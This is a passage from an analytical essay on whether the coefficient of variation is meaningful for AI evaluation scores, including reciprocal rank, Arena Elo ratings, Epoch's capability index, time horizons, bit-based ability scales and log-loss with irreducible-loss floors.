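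Norbert Fuhr objected in 2017 that reciprocal rank drops as much from first place to second as it does from second place to finding nothing. He concluded that the metric is only ordinal and that nobody should average it. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr extended the criticism to most popular metrics and proposed a repair. They score every possible results page of a given length with the metric, sort the pages by score, and use each page's position in that order as its new score. This keeps the metric's ranking of pages but makes the steps between scores equal.

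Replacing reciprocal ranks with equally spaced scores can reverse which of two systems has the higher average. Suppose system A ranks the first relevant document first for one query and tenth for another, while system B ranks it third both times. The average reciprocal rank is 0.55 for A and 0.33 for B. If the score instead falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0.1 for tenth, and is 0 if no relevant document appears in the top ten, A still averages 0.55 but B averages 0.80.

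Ferrante and colleagues compared the original and converted versions of seven metrics, including reciprocal rank, on several collections from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation programme. Converting the metrics substantially changed the order of the systems' average scores. It also changed, on average, 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly, meaning by more than chance would readily produce. Some significant differences disappeared and others appeared. The effect of conversion varied widely between significance tests.

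Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defended the original metrics, arguing that unequal steps are harmless if something outside the data justifies them. For example, a university pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps in pay are unequal, but if ten professors together earn $8,250 a week, their average pay is still $825, and the provost can plan a budget with that figure.

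Moffat then imagined a search company whose market research shows that users would pay one cent for a page with a relevant document in first place, half a cent if it comes second and a third of a cent if it comes third. For those users, the average reciprocal rank is the average revenue per query in cents. The equal-step version implies that moving the first relevant document from 99th place to 100th lowers the page's value to a user as much as moving it from first place to second, which Moffat found implausible. He thought that critics of a metric should bring evidence about what users find useful, rather than object only that its values are unevenly spaced.

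Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that an interval scale requires equal spacing among the things measured, and that a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not make the spacing equal. They also objected that Moffat used "meaningful" in its everyday sense instead of its technical one, and denied that the professors' salaries form an interval scale or have a proper average.

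That denial goes too far. Pay is an amount of money, which has a true zero, and the average in euros remains correct however few pay grades a university has. Moffat's case for reciprocal rank is weaker, because his market research is fictional and real users may not value results in those proportions. The 25% figure shows that the spacing affects conclusions, as Moffat had said it would, but not which spacing matches users' experience.

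Moffat's position offers only limited support for using a CV on capability scores. He accepted that little can be read into a mean of numbers that someone was completely free to choose. He also gave an example in which the question determines whether the zero is meaningful. Unix computers record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For most purposes this is an interval scale, but for measuring how long ago 1970 began it is a ratio scale, and 50,000,000 is twice as far from that date as 25,000,000.

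Reciprocal rank arguably has a zero of this kind, since a results page with nothing relevant may well be worth nothing to the user. The ECI lacks one, because an ECI of zero is not the natural starting point for any question people have about models.

### From the published figures to ability

Defenders of the strict view can grant most of what Lord's story shows. Zand Scholten and Borsboom pointed out that the statistician's conclusion is about how strongly the machine is biased towards low numbers, not about the players, for whom the numbers are only labels. They showed that the average measures this bias on an interval scale. Drawing from two machines in turn gives a bias halfway between theirs, much as mixing equal volumes of water gives a temperature halfway between the two. Lord's test therefore obeys Stevens's rule when the property being measured is the machine's bias.

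The same check separates two claims about AI models. The claim that the newer group's published scores have a higher CV describes a list of figures, and it is true or false as it stands. But the claim that the newer models vary more in ability, relative to their average, needs a true zero for ability, which no calculation on those figures can provide. Hand allowed almost anything in a first search for patterns, but warned that a pattern that exists for only one arbitrary choice of numbers is unlikely to be of empirical interest. The comparison of CVs on Epoch AI's scale is such a pattern.

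The two camps disagree less in practice than in their slogans. In a less-read follow-up of 1954, Lord recommended statistics based on order alone for anyone who wants their conclusion about an ordinal property not to depend on the scale. Velleman and Wilkinson wanted analysts to start from the data and the question, then check whether it is reasonable to expect the scale their conclusion requires. Zand Scholten and Borsboom asked researchers to name the property they care about, give plausible arguments for its scale type and make sure their conclusions don't depend on one particular version of the scale. They did not ask for proof of scale type before research begins, which they thought would bring psychology to a halt.

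By any of these standards, an analyst may calculate the CV of a set of ECI scores and publish it, with the date and the anchor values, as a description of those scores. But to claim that one group of models varies more in ability than another, the analyst would need a reason to think that the scale's zero is meaningful.

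## The case for converting scores to a scale with a zero

Some scores with a conventional zero are logarithms of a quantity that has a true zero. Undoing the logarithm recovers that quantity, and its CV is permissible even under Stevens's rules. This argument is strong for Elo ratings. For capability indices, it needs an extra assumption about the unit, and critics deny that any such conversion yields a measure of capability itself.

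### From ratings to strengths

If R is a competitor's Elo rating, define

$$S = 10^{R/400}$$

This positive number is the competitor's Bradley-Terry strength. Putting it into the Elo formula gives

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{S_A}{S_A + S_B}$$

so the odds of A beating B are the ratio of their strengths. If the publisher adds c points to every rating, each strength becomes

$$10^{(R+c)/400} = 10^{c/400}\,S$$

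Moving the zero of the ratings multiplies every competitor's strength S by the same factor. This only changes the unit of the strengths, so their CV stays the same.

The table converts the six leading companies' Arena ratings of March 2026, taking DeepSeek's strength as 1.

| Company | Rating | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1.58 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 1.50 |
| Google | 1,494 | 1.50 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 1.39 |
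| Alibaba | 1,449 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 1.00 |

The strengths have a mean of 1.353 and a standard deviation of 0.227, so their CV is about 17%. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating raises the CV of the ratings from 2.1% to 6.6%, but the CV of the strengths does not change. Likewise, the best US model's 39-point lead over the best Chinese one is 2.7% or 8.4% of a rating, depending on the zero, but it is a 25% lead in strength wherever the publisher puts the zero.

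When ratings are this close together, the CV of the strengths is roughly the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by ln(10)/400, which here gives 18%. The actual CV of 17% therefore contains much the same information as the standard deviation in points, and doesn't mean the models are further apart than their ratings suggested. For the six companies in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, the CV of the strengths is 29%, so it fell by 41% between the two editions, while the standard deviation of the ratings fell by 38%.

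The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should have kept players' raw strengths instead of converting them to Elo ratings. He compares a contest to a draw from a hat, in which each player puts in a number of tickets equal to their strength, and the owner of the drawn ticket wins. An Elo rating is the base-10 logarithm of that strength, multiplied by 400, plus about 1,200. Ord counts three arbitrary constants in this conversion. He concludes that "Linear progress in Elo is really exponential progress in the raw quantity."

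In *General capability*, an essay on why AI progress lacks a good scale, Lewis (2026) credits Ord with teaching him this and explains what the zero means. A competitor with zero strength always loses, and doubling a competitor's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. If a model wins half its votes against one rival and 80% against another, doubling its strength would raise those shares to 67% and 89%.

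Ties complicate this slightly because the Elo formula gives the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw, as a reader noted in the comments on Lewis's essay. Where ties are common, doubling a competitor's strength doubles the ratio of its points to its opponent's, counting a tie as half a point each, rather than its odds of an outright win.

Lewis also points out that nobody can reach zero strength in many games, because the game breaks down when someone plays to lose. This is a weak objection, since the kelvin scale has a true zero even though nobody can cool anything to 0 kelvin.

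A single strength for each competitor can't predict its results against every opponent if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested records of real contests, including votes on language models, and found that most of the games deviated significantly from the Bradley-Terry model and from the assumption that strengths stay constant. Where the deviations are large, a competitor's strength is an average over the opponents it happened to meet, so a different mix of opponents could change the CV.

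Other models of contests can fit the results about as well as the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) cites a 1992 finding by Stern that the alternatives are often very similar in practice. But only the Bradley-Terry model gives players strengths whose ratio equals the odds of one beating the other. If a bell curve converts rating gaps into win rates instead, no single change in a player's ability doubles their odds of beating every opponent. Lopsided matches can help decide between the models. According to Lewis, chess replaced the bell curve with the logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted.

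The six companies' models are closely matched, with no expected win rate above 61%, so their odds against one another would be similar on either curve. The claim that zero strength means certain defeat goes far beyond what has been tested by the votes.

### Why the ECI needs an outside rule

The ECI also comes from a logistic curve, so it seems natural to exponentiate it too. The trouble is that its unit is as arbitrary as its zero. As Ho and colleagues noted, their model fits equally well after adding a constant δ to every capability and difficulty, or after dividing them all by a constant k and multiplying every slope by k. The exponentials of the capabilities then change as follows:

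$$e^{C+\delta} = e^{\delta}\,e^{C} \qquad\qquad e^{C/k} = \left(e^{C}\right)^{1/k}$$

Shifting the original scores doesn't change the CV of the converted scores, as with Elo ratings, but changing the original unit raises every converted value to a power, which does change the CV. Measurement theorists call a scale that still allows this power change a log-interval scale.

Elo avoids the problem because a rule fixes the power, namely that the ratio of two strengths must equal the odds. No single rule of this kind works for the ECI. In its model, the odds of a correct answer on a benchmark with slope α are

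$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{e^{C}}{e^{D}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

and α differs between benchmarks. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by e to the power 10α. With the slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, that is a factor of 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Each benchmark therefore implies a different power. Lewis says that the slope is in effect the unit of ability, so a model that needs several slopes concedes that the tests measure ability in different units.

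The next table applies several rules to the two groups of models whose CVs earlier swapped order when the zero moved. The figures are only illustrative because they use the same straight-line conversion to the published scale.

| Rule that fixes the unit | CV of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus | CV of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ECI points multiply strength by 10, as with Elo | 1.9% | 2.7% |
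| Strength is proportional to the odds on WinoGrande | 14% | 19% |
| Strength is proportional to the odds on WeirdML | 25% | 35% |
| 5 ECI points double strength | 41% | 57% |
| Strength is the time horizon that Ho and colleagues' formula predicts | 45% | 62% |
| Strength is proportional to the odds on ARC-AGI | 57% | 79% |

The newer group has the larger CV in every row. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gaps between its three models are 0.14 and 0.25 units, compared with 0.07 and 0.20 for the older group. When both gaps are wider in one group, no choice of unit can reverse the order. Exponentiating therefore gives a definite answer here, whereas before, the answer depended on the choice of zero. The order could still depend on the unit in other cases, such as when one group has a single model well above the rest and the other has a single model well below.

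The sizes of the CVs, however, depend on the conversion rule. The older group's CV ranges from 1.9% to 57%, so anyone who reports one of these figures needs a reason to prefer its rule. The rule in the first row is the hardest to justify, because the 400 in the Elo formula comes from chess and has nothing to do with the ECI's unit.

### Time horizon as the rule

The time horizon is a good candidate because it is a length of time, which has a true zero. Ho and colleagues took the models whose time horizons METR had measured, used a random 60% or so to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest for checking. They found

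$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

in minutes, with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm. The formula gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. The 4.58 has no effect on the CV, and the 3.69 supplies the missing power.

The power is not very precise. It implies that a horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points, whereas Epoch AI's rule of thumb when it launched the index was 5. Using 5 instead lowers the newer group's CV from 62% to 57%. Ho and colleagues also tried predicting horizons from single benchmarks. The median R² across the 18 with enough data was only 0.62, so the combined index does better than a typical benchmark. But if the horizon defines the unit, it seems more direct to take the CV of the horizons METR has measured and use the formula only for models METR has not tested.

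Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, gives a theoretical reason to think that a horizon resembles a strength. (Ord made his remarks about Elo in reply to this post.) Suppose that a task draws some random numbers, more of them if the task is longer, and that a model draws some from the same distribution. The model succeeds if it has the highest number overall. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so with n draws for the model and m for the task,

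$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n}{n + m}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a task as the opponent. The idea is that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step. If m is proportional to the task's length, the formula matches METR's success curve with steepness β = 1. Doubling a model's horizon would then double its odds of success on every task.

Hilton checked the steepness that METR's code produces for 14 models and got values from 0.71 to 1.13. At these values, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.6 to 2.2. He expected values slightly below 1, because errors in measuring how long tasks take would flatten the curve. He also conceded that the theory leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest one.

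Ratios of horizons are robust to some arbitrary choices. Lewis thinks that if METR had timed slower people, all its task lengths would probably have grown by about the same factor, which would leave the CV about the same. The choice of success rate would also make no difference to the CV if β were the same for every model, because the horizon at 80% would then be a fixed fraction of the horizon at 50%.

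The choice of success rate can change the CV a great deal. Lewis reports 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of about 2.5. At 80% success the ratio is only about 1.4. The CV of the two models is 60% at 50% success and 24% at 80% success. Both measures have a true zero, so scale type gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Measuring ability in bits

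Another way to get a true zero is to build it into the test, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) does with C-test ONE in *Artificiality's First Exam*. Each question shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia and continues clockwise round the Mediterranean.

A question's difficulty comes from a small language model that serves as a reference machine. Hernández-Orallo's procedure looks for the cheapest hint that enables this model to continue the sequence correctly, and defines difficulty as

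$$Kt = -\log_2 P(\text{hint} \mid \text{terms shown}) + \log_2 \tau$$

where P is the probability that the reference machine gives to the hint and τ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it processes in answering. If the hint has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the machine uses 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 40 + 10 = 50 bits. The formula is a version of Levin complexity, which measures how much searching it takes to find a solution. A logistic curve then describes how a model's success falls as difficulty rises, and the model's ability is the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50%.

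Hernández-Orallo claims that these abilities are on a ratio scale. If they are, changing the reference machine should change only the unit, which would multiply every ability by the same factor. It should not also add a constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. He tested twelve models using Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning as reference machines. The correlations between the three sets of abilities were all at least 0.985. Straight lines fitted between pairs of sets had intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits, with 95% intervals that all included zero. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, which is consistent with a change of unit.

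The way the curves were fitted makes this result less impressive. For every real question, Hernández-Orallo added two artificial data points with perfect success at zero difficulty, which forces each curve to start near 100% success there. Under Qwen3-14B, this meant 102 artificial points alongside 51 real questions, the easiest of which had a difficulty of about 8 bits.

The artificial points matter most for the two weakest models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered only about 9% of a larger set of 71 questions. Their curves have to fall from near 100% almost at once, which puts their abilities at around 9 bits under Qwen3-14B. Without these points, the curves might have crossed 50% below zero or not at all. In most of the comparisons, the two models sit close to the origin and pull the fitted lines towards it.

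Hernández-Orallo repeated the check without them. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, and the intercepts were still compatible with zero but less certain. The paper also lists the difficulties at which each model's success falls to two thirds and to one third. Taking the midpoint of these two difficulties as the model's ability reproduces the intercepts for all twelve models. For the ten stronger models, the intercepts are +11, +10 and +4 bits, each plus or minus roughly 30 bits. The artificial points also affect these ten curves, though probably less, since strong models answer most easy questions correctly.

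The check could also miss an error that all three machines share. Suppose every ability is 20 bits too high under both Qwen models. Because their units differ by a factor of 1.46, the intercept would move by only 0.46 × 20, or about 9 bits, which is well within the uncertainty. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning have nearly the same unit, so comparing them would reveal almost nothing about such an error.

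The CVs for the ten stronger models agree well, at 23%, 22% and 22% under the three reference machines. But if the true zero were 30 bits higher or lower than the one in the paper, the 23% would become 30% or 18%. Refitting the curves without the artificial points would be a better test, as would adding more models of low but measurable ability.

Even with a well-established zero, the CV would depend on whether ability is measured in bits or as an amount of search. Bits are logarithms, so each extra bit doubles the search needed to solve a question, and the amount of search also has a true zero. The ten models' abilities run from about 77 to 160 bits. Measured by search, the strongest model is some 500 times ahead of the next, which puts the CV close to its maximum of 316% for ten models. The zero of the bit scale also depends slightly on the unit of search. Counting characters instead of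 tokens, at about four per token, would add 2 bits to every question.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, likewise built a zero into their scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions. They describe the scales as running from zero to infinity and as well grounded in measurement theory. Level 0 means no demand of that kind, levels 1 to 4 mark increasing demand, and the top level covers 5 and above. They derive a model's ability on each scale from how its success falls as the level rises.

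An absence of demand is a natural zero, but a CV also requires equal steps above it. Each level is a verbal description with three example questions, and different descriptions could have put the top levels further apart. Three models with abilities of 2, 3 and 4 have a CV of 33%. Squaring the levels keeps the zero and the order but raises the CV to 62%. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scales with a use that depends only on order. A model with ability 2 should fail a question with demand 4 on the same scale, whatever the distance between the two levels.

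### Link functions and the limits of the data

Lewis accepts that Bradley-Terry strengths are on a ratio scale but denies that this solves the problem for AI capability. One of his objections is that an index like the ECI gets its equal units from the assumed link function, not from the benchmark results. With a logistic curve of slope 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability, and so is a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve would give different units for the same scores.

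Lewis cites a comparison by Epoch AI's researchers in which the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about equally well, with R² values of 0.8641 and 0.8683 respectively, so the data do little to settle which curve is right. The choice matters because exponentiating gives a natural zero only because the logistic curve never quite reaches 0%. On the straight line, the score reaches 0% at a finite capability, which differs between benchmarks, and there is no reason to exponentiate.

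The ECI also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts this. Mokken scaling drops the assumption and requires only that better models score higher. It can still rank models, but any increasing function of the capabilities fits equally well, so neither the zero nor the standard deviation has a fixed meaning.

One reply is that researchers could select benchmarks with equal slopes. This would give a Rasch model, in which the same gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. The exponential of ability would then be a Bradley-Terry strength, with questions as the opponents. Lewis agrees that this would work mathematically, but expects that finding suitable benchmarks would be laborious. He also mentions a puzzle from the psychologist Joel Michell. If questions separated models perfectly,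 so that every model above a threshold succeeded and every model below it failed, the results would only rank the models. The equal units depend on models sometimes failing questions within their ability, and it seems odd that a better test would remove those units.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor issue for the overall picture of progress, because most reasonable curves give similar trends. The choice can matter more for a CV, because exponentiating the scores can turn modest changes in the spacing of the top models into large changes in the CV.

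### From winning to capability

The other objection is that even a perfect measurement may not be proportional to the construct people care about. A test can give a true ratio scale for winning contests or answering questions without giving one for that construct. Lewis shows this by turning an exam into a contest. If one student answers 6 of 10 questions correctly and another answers 4, their odds of success are 3:2 and 2:3, so the first has 2.25 times the strength of the second. Few people would conclude that the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics. Similarly, a model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has about 1,000 times its strength, but isn't necessarily 1,000 times as good at programming.

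The problem arises even in chess, where being good is largely a matter of winning. The best engines now never lose to people, so by that measure they would be infinitely stronger. Lewis suggests that this is partly because losing at a high level requires a clear mistake, and engines don't make clear mistakes. Avoiding mistakes is an important part of chess skill but arguably not all of it.

His example of a hiring contest shows a problem for Arena. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. A recruiter who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. The gap in strength therefore depends on the recruiter, even though the candidates are the same.

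Arena's voters are in the same position as the recruiters. If they judged answers more carefully and every log-odds doubled, each strength would be squared, and the CV of the six companies' models would rise from 17% to 31%. If every log-odds halved, the CV would fall to 9%. As with the ECI, the strengths could be raised to a different power, but here the voters determine which. The fall in the CV from 29% to 17% between the two Stanford HAI editions could mean that the models have converged, or that voters now find it harder to tell good answers apart.

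This objection does not apply if the question is only how models compare in winning votes, because the voters are then part of what the score measures. The 17% is meaningful for that question if a single strength value for each model predicts the votes well enough.

Time horizons raise the same difficulty. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that step would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in horizons. The logarithm of the horizon would then be closer to capability, but it has no true zero.

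Defenders could answer that this relies on intuition, and that perhaps capability grows exponentially but people perceive it on a logarithmic scale, as they roughly do with brightness and loudness. Lewis admits this is possible, but replies that METR proposed the time horizon partly because it is intuitive, so intuitions should count against it too. He thinks horizons are more plausible as a measure of economic usefulness, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but notes that longer horizons have not reliably led to higher productivity.

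A commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that temperature had similar problems. Thermometers that use different materials agree only at the points where they are calibrated to agree, and one could argue that the step from 10 to 100 kelvin equals the step from 100 to 1,000. Lewis himself compares AI measurement to early thermometry. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings, and physicists gradually improved the instruments and the theory until they had a temperature scale with a true zero. AI scales differ from each other much more. When the ECI rises linearly, time horizons grow exponentially, and no theory yet shows whether either is proportional to capability.

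## Whether log-loss has a true zero

Log-loss has a zero set by its formula, unlike Elo ratings and the ECI, whose publishers chose the zero. Log-loss is 0 when a model assigned probability 1 to everything that happened. This makes the CV of log-loss well defined for text, but for continuous quantities such as heights or temperatures, the CV changes with the units of the data. In both cases, measuring how far models are from the best possible predictor requires a different zero, which researchers can only estimate.

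### Text and other discrete outcomes

When a model assigns probabilities to separate outcomes, such as the possible next words, no probability exceeds 1, so no loss is below zero. The choice of logarithm base only sets the unit. Changing from nats to bits divides every loss by 0.693, so three models with losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 nats have losses of 2.89, 3.03 and 3.17 bits. The CV is 4.8% in both units.

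Log-loss on text is also a code length, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) call it in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, because anyone can use a model's probabilities to compress text. An outcome with probability 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits. The lengths of two compressed passages add up as physical lengths do, and a length of zero means there is nothing left to store. So even by Stevens's rules, it is meaningful to say that the third model needs 10% more bits than the first for the same text.

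This zero means no error, so it is not a true zero of capability, which would mean no ability. The CV of a set of losses is the spread of the models' errors relative to their average error. If models improve but the gaps between them stay the same, the CV of their losses rises and the CV of their Arena ratings falls.

### Tokenisers and bits per byte

Language models predict text token by token, and different models use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Loss per token is the total loss on a text divided by the model's own token count, so its unit differs between models.

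Suppose model A divides a passage into 250 tokens and model B divides it into 200, and both have a total loss of 500 nats. They predict the passage equally well, but A's loss is 2.0 nats per token and B's is 2.5, so the CV of the two per-token losses is 16%. If B's total loss were 460 nats, B would be the better predictor but would still have the higher loss per token, at 2.3.

The remedy is to divide every model's total by the same count. Bits per byte does this by using the length of the original text:

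$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

where L is the loss in nats per token, T is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes. Model A scores 0.72 bits per byte, and so does model B if its total is also 500 nats. With a total of 460, B scores 0.66.

Any count that depends only on the text would give the same CV. Scheibner and colleagues used character counts to compare four models, whose tokens averaged between four and five characters, depending on the model and the text.

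### Continuous data

For a continuous quantity, every exact value has probability zero, so models give a probability density instead. If x is a person's height in centimetres, the density p(x) is the probability per centimetre near x, and the loss is −ln p(x). A density can be greater than 1, which makes the loss negative.

Now measure the same heights in another unit, so that each becomes y = ax. For millimetres, a is 10. The same probability is spread over a times as many units, which divides the density by a:

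$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{a} \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln p_Y(y) = -\ln p_X(x) + \ln a$$

Changing the unit of the data multiplies every value by a constant a, which adds ln a to every model's loss. This changes the mean but not the standard deviation, as when a publisher adds points to a set of ratings. The next table shows the effect on three hypothetical models that predict heights.

| Unit of height | Losses in nats | Mean | CV |
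|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetre | 3.70, 3.80, 3.90 | 3.80 | 2.6% |
| Centimetre | 1.40, 1.50, 1.60 | 1.50 | 6.7% |
| 4.48 centimetres | −0.10, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.00 | Undefined |
| Metre | −3.21, −3.11, −3.01 | −3.11 | −3.2% |

The models and their predictions are the same in every row. Log-loss on continuous data is therefore an interval scale, where only the gaps between models are fixed, and their size depends on whether loss is measured in nats or bits. Its zero has no special meaning, because losses can fall below it without limit as predictions become sharper. Replacing heights with their logarithms would also add the same constant to every model's average loss, equal to the average of ln |dy/dx| over the data.

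Rounding the data doesn't remove the problem. Heights recorded to the nearest millimetre are discrete, and a loss of zero means the model was certain of the correct height to the nearest millimetre. But rounding to the nearest centimetre makes the task easier and lowers every loss by about 2.3 nats, so the CV depends on how finely someone chose to record the heights.

*Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) reports a density-based figure of this kind. Its models fill in hidden measurements of gene activity in single cells, and it estimates that about 2.30 bits of uncertainty per hidden value would remain however large the models became. The estimate assumes that the errors follow a bell curve of constant width. Dividing all the measurements by eight would change this figure to −0.70 bits.

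### Irreducible loss

Even a perfect predictor has some loss when the data are partly random. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that assigns heads a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.611 nats, compared with 0.693 for a model that assigns 50% and 0.765 for one that assigns 90%. No forecast has an average loss below 0.611, the coin's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the coin is.

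The same split holds for any prediction task. Let p be the true probabilities and q the model's. Adding and subtracting ln p inside the average gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln q]}_{\text{log-loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln p]}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln \frac{p}{q}\right]}_{\text{divergence of the model from the data}}$$

The entropy is the irreducible loss, and it is the same for every model given the same information. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. For the model that predicts 50%, it is 0.693 − 0.611, or 0.082 nats. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this identity for language models and equates the irreducible loss with the loss of the best possible predictor.

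The divergence, or excess loss, has a true zero. This holds even for continuous data, because a change of units adds ln a to both the loss and the entropy, so their difference stays the same. If the irreducible loss for the heights were 1.20 nats in centimetres, the three models' excess losses would be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 nats in any unit, with a CV of 33%.

For text, both zeros are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how much storage each model would need should use the whole loss. Someone who wants to know how close models are to the best possible should subtract the irreducible loss, and the CV becomes

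$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu - E}$$

where E is the irreducible loss. Because E is subtracted only in the denominator, an error in estimating it matters more as models approach it.

### What researchers know about the floor

The best-known estimate for text comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

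$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, which they estimated at 1.69 and identified with the entropy of natural text. For models with losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the excess losses are then 0.31, 0.41 and 0.51, and their CV is 24%.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the formula and obtained an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. With a floor of 1.82, the CV of the same three models is 36%. Floors within two standard errors of 1.82 give CVs from 29% to 45%.

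The choice between the two floors can also reverse a comparison. The table adds a weaker group of models, with losses of 2.35, 2.60 and 2.85.

| Floor subtracted | CV of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 | CV of 2.35, 2.60 and 2.85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 1.69 | 24% | 27% |
| 1.82 | 36% | 32% |

The order changes at a floor of about 1.77, which is between the two estimates. But this floor is a property of the text, unlike the zero of the ECI, so we could in principle settle which group varies more with better data.

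Neither estimate should be subtracted from losses on other data, because each is a floor on the loss per token for one mixture of web pages, books and other text, split into tokens by one tokeniser.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the floor for a different mixture, text collected from the web in August 2026, at 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), within a range of 0.260 to 0.334. Three models with losses of 0.500, 0.525 and 0.550 nats per byte on that text would have an excess-loss CV of 12%, or 9% to 13% across the range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor their most important limitation. They study how much combining the predictions of a group of models improves on the group's average member. That improvement is a difference between two losses, so it doesn't depend on the floor, although its share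 of the excess loss does.

Two formulas fitted to the same losses can give very different floors. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted two formulas to the losses of 117 models they had trained on computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave a floor of 0.2193, while a more flexible one, called Farseer, gave a floor of less than one millionth. Luo and colleagues then trained three more models, each with the same large computing budget, and got losses of 0.2568, 0.2538 and 0.2585. The CV of these three models' excess losses is 6.5% with the first floor and 0.9% with the second.

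Farseer predicted the three losses better, with errors of about 1% or less compared with 1.7% to 3.5%. This is some evidence for its shape, but the models were still far from unlimited size, where the two floors apply. Luo and colleagues also argued that the floor is near zero because almost every long stretch of code occurs only once in a finite training set, so only one token ever follows it there. I think this shows only that a model could memorise its training set. They measured loss on code the models had not seen, where the next token can be uncertain even if the code before it is unique.

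Even with the formula fixed, quite different parameters can fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a search that maps all the near-best fits instead of returning one. In an artificial example, they found two fits within 1% of the best whose estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75. Across four real datasets, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, the estimates from fits at least as good as the standard method's differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. These factors describe forecasts of computing power, not errors in E, but E can trade off against the other parameters. A higher floor with a steeper curve above it may fit the same training runs about as well as a lower floor with a shallower curve.

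Models with different context lengths can also have different floors on the same text. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), a model's loss at each position converges to the entropy of the next token given the tokens before it. Extra context can lower that entropy but never raises it.

Nobody knows how low the floor for English falls as the context grows. From guessing games with people, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, concluded that the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that language models' losses on web text showed no sign of levelling off even at around 10,000 characters, although losses on poetry did seem to. They consider it possible that the entropy per character of some texts eventually falls to zero. If so, the excess loss with unlimited context would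 equal the whole loss for those texts, and the two zeros would coincide. Evidence for this would be hard to get, because entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes.

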